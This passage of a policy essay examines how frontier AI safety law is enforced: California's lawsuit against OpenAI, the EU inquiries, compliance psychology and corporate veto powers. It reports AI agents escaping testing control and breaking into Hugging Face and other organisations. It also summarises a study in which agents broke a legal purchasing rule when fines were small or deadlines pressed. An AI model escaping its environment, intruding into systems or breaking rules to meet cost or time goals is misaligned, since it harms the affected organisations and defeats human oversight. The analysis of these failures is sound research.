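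Enforcement is also more likely when several authorities can act. If five of them each have a 20% chance of acting, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is 67%. In practice their decisions aren't independent, because the same publicity tends to move all of them, and each may hope that another will do the work. Authorities can solve the second problem by working together. Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded answers about the Hugging Face intrusion, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. States have also sued OpenAI over harm to people who use ChatGPT. Florida's Attorney General sued both the company and Sam Altman in June 2026, and a bipartisan group of eight states sued in October.

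Private plaintiffs can sue even if officials won't. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them developing more advanced models, as Claims Journal reported. The nonprofits can't sue for SB 53's fines, so they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices. Since 2004, private plaintiffs suing under the main one, the Unfair Competition Law, have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. That is difficult when the complaint concerns a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Starting a suit is easier for people who have already suffered harm. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* mentions more than 30 such suits against OpenAI over a mass shooting in British Columbia.

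### California's case against OpenAI

By September 2026, Bonta was investigating OpenAI over the intrusion into Hugging Face. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that he said publicly that month that his office was also examining Anthropic, and that he called the matter a top priority. At the end of September, the California Department of Justice announced that it had subpoenaed OpenAI. On November 16, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed its models' role, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court.

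The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, neither of which is SB 53. The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is a section of the Civil Code that lets public officials act against a public nuisance, meaning something that harms or endangers a whole community. The state could still bring SB 53 into the case through the Unfair Competition Law, because breaking another statute can count as an unlawful practice. But according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state claims that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents into other organisations' systems.

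Bonta had good reasons to prefer the older laws. The state had already taken the position that OpenAI didn't have to report the intrusion under SB 53. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the act, thinks Governor Newsom was wrong to veto his broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The older laws also apply to companies that SB 53 doesn't fine, such as a smaller developer with $300 million in revenue that misleads its customers or creates a nuisance.

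The size of the penalties depends on how the court counts violations. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two companies, they would owe $400,000 in total. But a court could instead count, for example, the misleading statements that reached the public. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations of this law and a similar one on advertising. At $2,500 each, one defendant would need 32,000 violations to owe $80 million, the amount the company in the example gains by launching early.

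Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made from the practices, a remedy called *disgorgement*. Because disgorgement takes only the gain, it can't deter a breach by itself unless the company is sure to lose in court. A company that gains $80 million and has a 50% chance of having to give it up would still keep $40 million on average.

The injunction the state wants may matter more than the money. It would require OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. The nuisance claim supports such an order, but courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. California's courts used it to make paint manufacturers help pay for removing lead paint from homes, while Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply its state's nuisance law to opioid sales.

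No court has ruled on any of this, and the main claims have different standing:

| Claim | Source | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI | Admitted |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing | The state, citing what OpenAI told it | Reported by OpenAI; these weren't all cyberattacks |
| OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped | The state | Allegation |
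| OpenAI didn't follow its own internal policies | The state | Allegation |
| OpenAI obstructed the investigation | The state | Allegation; OpenAI says it has engaged constructively |
| OpenAI broke California law | The state | Allegation |

The claim about internal policies most resembles SB 53's duty to follow a published framework, but Bonta uses it to argue that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading.

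*California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If companies can make investigations slow and expensive by withholding records, officials will start fewer of them, and the state's threats will be less credible. The lawsuit gives the state another way to get the records, because each side in a civil case can demand documents from the other and ask a judge to enforce the demand.

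OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*. He said the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since July, and would keep working with Bonta's office. Other companies' failures are a weak legal defence, but they raise a fair question about enforcement, since Anthropic's models got into three outside organisations and Bonta has not announced a suit against Anthropic. He may need more time, or may see a difference in how the two companies behaved. The suit will deter developers less if they conclude that the state will pursue only the most notorious case.

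Bonta has sued one of the two companies whose investors have contributed most to the state's budget, which is good evidence of resolve. But he sued after an attack that made headlines around the world, so the lawsuit is weaker evidence of what would happen if a developer quietly skipped eleven days of testing and nobody got hurt.

### The European inquiries

The Commission gained its power to fine in August 2026, and in October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's intrusions, including whether they had affected any organisation in the EU. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as that month, though it might wait until January. Officially, the Commission is still only assessing their replies. On December 6, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc,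 2026) still described the proceedings as in preparation.

Opening proceedings wouldn't mean that either company had broken the law. The Commission has to send a company its preliminary findings and hear its side before imposing a fine, and the company can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. The companies also have a serious argument that the Act's research exemption covers their tests. If these cases took as long as the one against X, a decision would come around the end of 2028, after the companies had released many new models.

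A slow case can still deter a company that expects to be in business when the case ends, if the fine is large enough. It does little to deter a start-up that expects to have either won the race or gone bankrupt by 2028. The Commission can act faster if it uses its power to demand documents or restrict a model instead of waiting to impose a fine. It hasn't yet had to show whether it will use those powers against American companies over the US government's objections.

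### Pressure from Washington

The federal government has made state enforcement less certain. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws but dropped it in July, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*. In November, some members tried to put a similar provision in the annual defence bill. A bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general objected, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025), and Congress left the provision out. The president then threatened states with lawsuits in the executive order of December 2025.

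An executive order can't repeal a state statute. SB 53 stays valid unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down, so the threats don't change the company's legal duties. But they do give the company a reason to discount the penalty. If it thinks there is a 40% chance that the act will be overridden or struck down before a case against the company ends, it will count only 60% of any fine. That could be a mistake, because Congress might override the act for the future without forgiving earlier breaches.

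The same administration has also stopped a developer more abruptly than any state could. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic restored them on July 1. An analysis in Lawfare that October described the administration's approach as a de facto licensing system. If the company in the example lost sales during a 19-day withdrawal at the same rate it hoped to gain them by launching early, it would lose about $138 million, more than the $80 million it gains by skipping the test.

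The order showed that officials will act against an important American company, but it may do little to make developers finish their tests. A penalty deters a breach only to the extent that a company can avoid it by complying. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the government orders a withdrawal if a company skips its test, and a 15% chance if the company finishes it. Skipping the test then adds only five percentage points to the risk, an expected cost of about $7 million. Export controls govern who may receive a technology, not how developers test it. To use them to deter careless testing, the government would have to tell developers what would trigger them and leave those that complied alone.

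### Challenging a rule and ignoring it

A developer that doubts a law's validity can challenge it in court before officials enforce it. xAI sued over AB 2013, California's training-data law, before the state had enforced it against anyone (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). In April 2026 it also asked a court to block enforcement of Colorado's AI Act (Simpson, *xAI v. Bonta*). CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* contrasts xAI's position with that of Anthropic and OpenAI, which meanwhile began working to comply with AB 2013.

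A company that sues puts its objection before a judge, where officials and rivals can see it. It can ask the court to suspend the law during the case, but it must comply if the court refuses. Raz would similarly let the company judge the rule for itself but not act on that judgment. A company that skips the test without suing decides for itself that the law is invalid, and nobody else learns that it disputes the law.

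A developer can also sue for tactical reasons. Officials may hold off on enforcing a law that the courts could soon strike down, so even a weak challenge can delay enforcement by a year or two. Courts therefore have reason to decide such cases quickly, but suing is still different from disobeying. The company that launches on Friday could still argue that SB 53 is unconstitutional if Bonta sued it later. By then the model would be on sale, and if the company lost the argument, it would be too late for a judge to make it finish the test before launch.

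## Compliance that does not depend on penalties

The company may still wait the eleven days even if it is sure that no official will learn about its unfinished test, or that none would sue. The people in the launch meeting may think the state has the right to make such rules. The safety engineers may refuse to approve a half-finished test because other engineers would think less of them. Or the company's release software may block publication of a model until someone has uploaded every required result, so nobody in the meeting considers skipping the test.

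### Following a rule when nobody is watching

Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, tested whether people obey a rule that costs them money and helps nobody. Participants moved a circle across a screen, past a red traffic light, to a finishing line. They started with 20 units of money and lost one every second. The instructions said that the rule was to wait for green, but also that people would earn most by moving as fast as possible. Participants were anonymous, and jumping the light harmed nobody and carried no penalty. Even so, 70% of nearly 5,000 people waited, which cost them around half their money.

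This is more obedience than Schauer's work might suggest, but his test requires that people's moral reasons also favor disobedience, and here only a small sum of money did. Obedience also depended on how clearly people saw the cost. In another group, participants first answered questions to check that they understood what waiting would cost them, and only 58% waited. Some of the difference may come from people in the first group who waited by mistake. Still, a launch meeting that opens with the sales forecast similarly draws attention to the cost of complying.

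About 90% of a separate group of onlookers judged that most people would consider jumping the light inappropriate, and participants were more likely to jump it if they saw others do so. An engineer who hears that a rival's engineers skip their tests may therefore care less about finishing her own, even if she has no interest in winning the race.

### Tyler's evidence on legitimacy

Tyler's best-known study, *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), examined why people obey laws they could often break safely. According to Hamilton's *Understanding Legal Compliance* (1991), Tyler's team interviewed a random sample of 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone in the spring of 1984, for about 25 minutes each, and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. The team asked how often people broke everyday laws and what they thought of the police and courts. Interviewing the same people twice let Tyler examine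 whether their behaviour changed along with their opinions.

In *Obeying the Law in America*, Tyler describes comparing three influences on whether people obey the law: the risk of being caught, the legitimacy of the authorities, and whether people thought the conduct was wrong. Legitimacy means people's sense that they ought to obey an authority, whether or not it could punish them. He found that legitimacy and morality both influenced compliance, and Hamilton reports that they mattered more than self-interest. Legitimacy depended heavily on whether people thought the authorities followed fair procedures. People who had dealt with the police or courts cared about being able to tell their side of the story, even if they didn't get the result they wanted.

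Hamilton found the argument powerful but noted that other causal models might fit the same data. The follow-up results are the most useful for identifying causes, but they also rest on the smallest samples. Only 291 people in the second round had dealt with the police or courts when they had something at stake.

The findings are harder to apply to a frontier developer. Tyler's respondents were individuals reporting their own behaviour, and few of them stood to gain much by breaking a traffic law, let alone $80 million. A company also has no sense of legitimacy apart from that of its employees, and those who most respect the law may not be involved in deciding whether to launch a model. Surveys of American employees offer some support for extending the findings to companies, since those who thought their employer's rules were legitimate and matched their own values were more likely to follow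 them. But an employee who faithfully follows company policy will help to break the law if the policy is to launch a model illegally.

Fair procedure may still matter to the people who run developers. When OpenAI complained that California's lawsuit appeared to single it out, it was accusing the state of not being neutral. The attorney general could answer such complaints by explaining how his office chooses its cases. Giving developers more of a say is riskier. Dropping independent audits from SB 53 at its opponents' request may have made the law look fairer to the industry but less fair to everyone else.

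### When a fine becomes a price

A penalty can weaken the motives that already made people comply. The standard example is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay behind if they didn't. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Then six centres, chosen at random, began charging 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child whose parents came more than ten minutes late. The other four made no change. After twelve weeks, the six centres dropped the fine.

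| Weeks | Late arrivals per week at the six centres with the fine | Late arrivals per week at the other four |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–16, with the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

The fine roughly doubled lateness, and removing it didn't bring lateness back down. Gneezy and Rustichini offered two main explanations and couldn't rule out either. Parents may have felt bad about taking advantage of a teacher's generosity until the fine made her time something they could buy. Or, whether or not they felt guilty, they may have worried that the centre would do something worse to persistent latecomers, such as expelling a child, and taken the small fine as a sign that it wouldn't.

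Both explanations could apply to SB 53. Before the act, a developer that broke a published safety promise couldn't be sure how governments would react. Now a company might see the act's $1 million cap as the worst it could face, though California's nuisance suit against OpenAI suggests it could face worse.

The legal scholar Robert Cooter had already distinguished the two kinds of payment in "Prices and Sanctions" (1984), which Cato Institute's *Planning Their Way to Poverty* summarises. A *price* is money you pay for doing something permitted, and a *sanction* is a penalty for doing something forbidden. People facing a price decide whether each extra bit of the activity is worth it, so a small change in the price changes what some of them do. A sanction makes the cost jump when someone crosses a line, usually by more than enough to deter most people. People therefore respond more to where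 the line is than to the exact size of the sanction.

Cooter recommends sanctions when officials know how people should behave but can't measure the harm in each case, and prices when they can measure the harm but don't know how people should behave. By this reasoning, regulators should sanction developers who skip safety tests. Most skipped tests do no harm, but one might contribute to a catastrophe, so nobody can calculate the right charge for each. It is easier to decide that developers should finish the tests they promised.

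But Cooter also explains how to tell a price from a sanction in practice. A price usually depends on the harm done and never on the offender's state of mind, whereas a sanction usually takes state of mind into account. California scales its fines to the severity of the violation and mostly ignores motive, so by this criterion they look more like prices. The EU fines only intentional or negligent breaches, so its fines are closer to sanctions.

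### How well the day-care result holds up

The original experiment involved only ten centres. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated it with six centres that introduced a fine and four that did not, recording each family's lateness separately. Lateness rose again, most among families that had often been late before, and rose further when the fine ended. The repetition makes a chance result less likely, but the same two researchers ran both experiments in the same kind of setting.

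Other tests complicate the picture. In an online survey about the day-care situation, people said they would be late less often when there was a fine, though they might act differently on a busy afternoon. *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection* (Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote, 2001) found that drivers in Israel ran far fewer red lights when the fine went up.

*Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (2019) may explain some of the disagreement. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup paid people in advance to do a task, and anyone who didn't do it left a partner with extra work. Fines paid to the partner made no difference on average, but people who generally cared about others did the task less often when there was a fine, and more selfish people did it more often. When the fine went to the experimenter, so that it no longer looked like compensation, the people who cared about others complied more.

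That result suggests that a fine paid to the state should do less damage than one paid to the people the breach endangers. But treating a payment as a price doesn't always encourage people to pay it. In an experiment in *Fines vs. Fees* (Teixeira, 2024), participants could take money from someone else, and a fee paid beforehand reduced the taking more than an equal fine imposed afterwards.

A small fine therefore probably does little harm in a company that already decides by comparing costs, because that company has no moral motive for the fine to weaken. It is more dangerous in a company whose staff would have finished the test anyway. Someone in the launch meeting can now answer the head of safety's objection by saying that the company can afford the $1 million. A fine too large to dismiss would strengthen her position.

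### AI agents that have to follow a rule

AI agents may do some of the work of complying with the law. Developers already give agents much of their technical work, and an agent could run safety tests or draft a transparency report. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) gave twelve language models an inconvenient rule to follow. The study tested AI agents, not companies, so its results don't show whether a board would pay a fine to launch early.

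Each model acted as the purchasing assistant of a simulated company, with instructions to be careful about costs, and had to recommend a supplier of toner cartridges. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800. A state rule called for an environmental certificate, and the cheapest supplier that had one charged $5,200. The researchers varied the wording of the rule and the penalty, and ran each version 25 times. Across all versions, the most compliant model chose a certified supplier 89.5% of the time and the least compliant 43.5%. Neither benchmark scores nor the developers' descriptions of how they had trained the models predicted how often a model would comply.

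The overall figures overstate the models' disregard for binding rules, because a third of the prompt versions stated that the rule wasn't mandatory. When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time. The researchers then added to the prompt that the fine was $2,400 and an audit was unlikely.

| Model | Complied with the command, no penalty mentioned | Complied with the command, small fine and unlikely audit |
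|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 96% |
| The other five | 100% | 100% |

With so few runs of each version, the smaller drops could be chance, but the first two are far too large to be chance. Okamoto and colleagues compare the drops to the day-care result. The comparison is imperfect because the prompt introduced the fine and the low risk of an audit together, so the models may have reacted to the low risk. With a large fine and a likely audit, Gemini 3 Flash went back to complying every time.

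Urgency lowered compliance the most. When the prompt described the rule neutrally, with a small fine, and the user said there was a deadline, no model complied more than 9% of the time. Adding an instruction to follow all laws regardless of what the user asked raised Qwen 3.5 Flash's compliance to 100%, but no other model got above 45%. Saying that a similar company had paid a fine worked much better on some models, raising Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92%.

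If a manager says a launch can't wait, an AI agent with eleven days of tests left to run might cut them short. A team of engineers might include one who objects, but a hundred copies of the same agent may all give in to the same message. Kolt (2026) argues in *Superintelligence and Law* that such agents become subjects of law in practice, whatever their legal status, because their actions either comply with the law or break it.

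The experiment mostly used models that anyone can download, and buying toner is very different from testing for biological weapons, so a developer's own agents may do better or worse. The developer can find out by giving them a similar test. It can also read their explanations. In 96% of the violations, the model mentioned the rule it was breaking, so a person who checked its reasoning would have had a good chance of noticing.

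### Starting with persuasion

A regulator that wants to keep people's goodwill without letting companies exploit it could use the pyramid of options that Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Persuasion is at the bottom, followed by warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties, and the suspension and loss of a licence. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up if a company keeps breaking the rule, and moves back down once the company complies. *What Is Intrinsic Compliance Motivation?* (2025) contrasts regulation based on trust with regulation based on monitoring, and a regulator following the pyramid uses both in turn.

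Ayres and Braithwaite thought a regulator that punished every breach would make well-meaning companies resentful and legalistic, while one that only persuaded would be easy to cheat. They also thought persuasion would work better if everyone knew the regulator could take drastic action later. Evidence from other industries is at least compatible with this, since only combinations of measures consistently deterred corporate offending.

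The February dispute over the wording of OpenAI's framework would have suited the bottom of the pyramid. An official could have asked the company to publish a clearer version by a set date, without deciding whether the ambiguity was an honest mistake. By September, when the Midas Project made its second allegation, a responsive regulator would have had reason to be less patient.

California's enforcement pyramid is too short to work well, however, because SB 53 provides no penalty stronger than a small fine. The European Commission can go further and restrict a model.

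A patient regulator also lets every company break the rules once with little penalty. If the first skipped test brings only a warning, the company keeps its $80 million and can comply from then on. That might be tolerable for a late report, but not for a test that might have shown that the model can help someone make a pathogen. For such tests, the regulator should start with a response much stronger than persuasion.

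### Who could stop the launch

Persuasion works only if it reaches someone who can stop the launch. The board of directors has the most formal power to do so. Both OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware, where directors may not knowingly have a company break the law, even if the profit exceeds the fine. Delaware's Court of Chancery made this point in 2011 in a case about Massey Energy, a coal company with a long record of safety violations. But shareholders usually have to sue to enforce this duty, and those who have just made money from an early launch may not want to.

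Directors must also try in good faith to monitor the risks most important to the business. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, because the board allegedly had no system for overseeing food safety. The company's products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. A frontier developer's directors might face a similar suit if they never asked whether its models had passed their tests.

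A board's formal power can fail if the staff side with the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. Any director who wants to stop a launch that the staff support will remember this, even though the dispute wasn't about a skipped test.

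Compliance officers are more likely than directors to know on day three that the test has stopped. But they usually advise rather than decide, and the chief executive they would have to contradict often sets their pay and can dismiss them. A company could let its head of compliance block a release and allow only the board to dismiss her. If the chief executive could still dismiss her, she could be replaced with someone more agreeable before the next launch.

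Engineers know the most about the test but have the least authority. In some fields, professional licensing makes up for this. A structural engineer can lose her licence for approving an unsafe bridge, which gives her a reason to refuse and an explanation her employer will understand. AI engineers are not licensed, so they can't refuse on these grounds.

Managers can overrule even experienced engineers. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, recommended waiting because cold weather might stop the rockets' seals from working. NASA objected, and a senior Thiokol manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company withdrew its recommendation. The seals failed, and all seven astronauts died.

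Several people with a veto are harder to overrule than one. If three people must approve a release, and each independently has a 30% chance of refusing when a test is unfinished, there is a 66% chance that at least one refuses. The chance is lower if each leaves it to the others to refuse, as the authorities that could sue do with lawsuits.

Someone who loses the argument can take it to the board, report the breach to the state with whatever protection whistleblower law gives her, or resign. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had become a lower priority than products. Resigning can warn outsiders, but it also removes someone who might have objected to the next launch.

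A developer can make its safety staff harder to overrule by writing their powers into its framework. If the framework forbids any release without the head of safety's approval, overruling her breaches SB 53 as well as company policy. The release software could enforce the same rule by blocking a model's release until she has approved it. Someone senior could probably still order an engineer to bypass the software, but that would have to be deliberate, and it would leave a record that an auditor or court could find.
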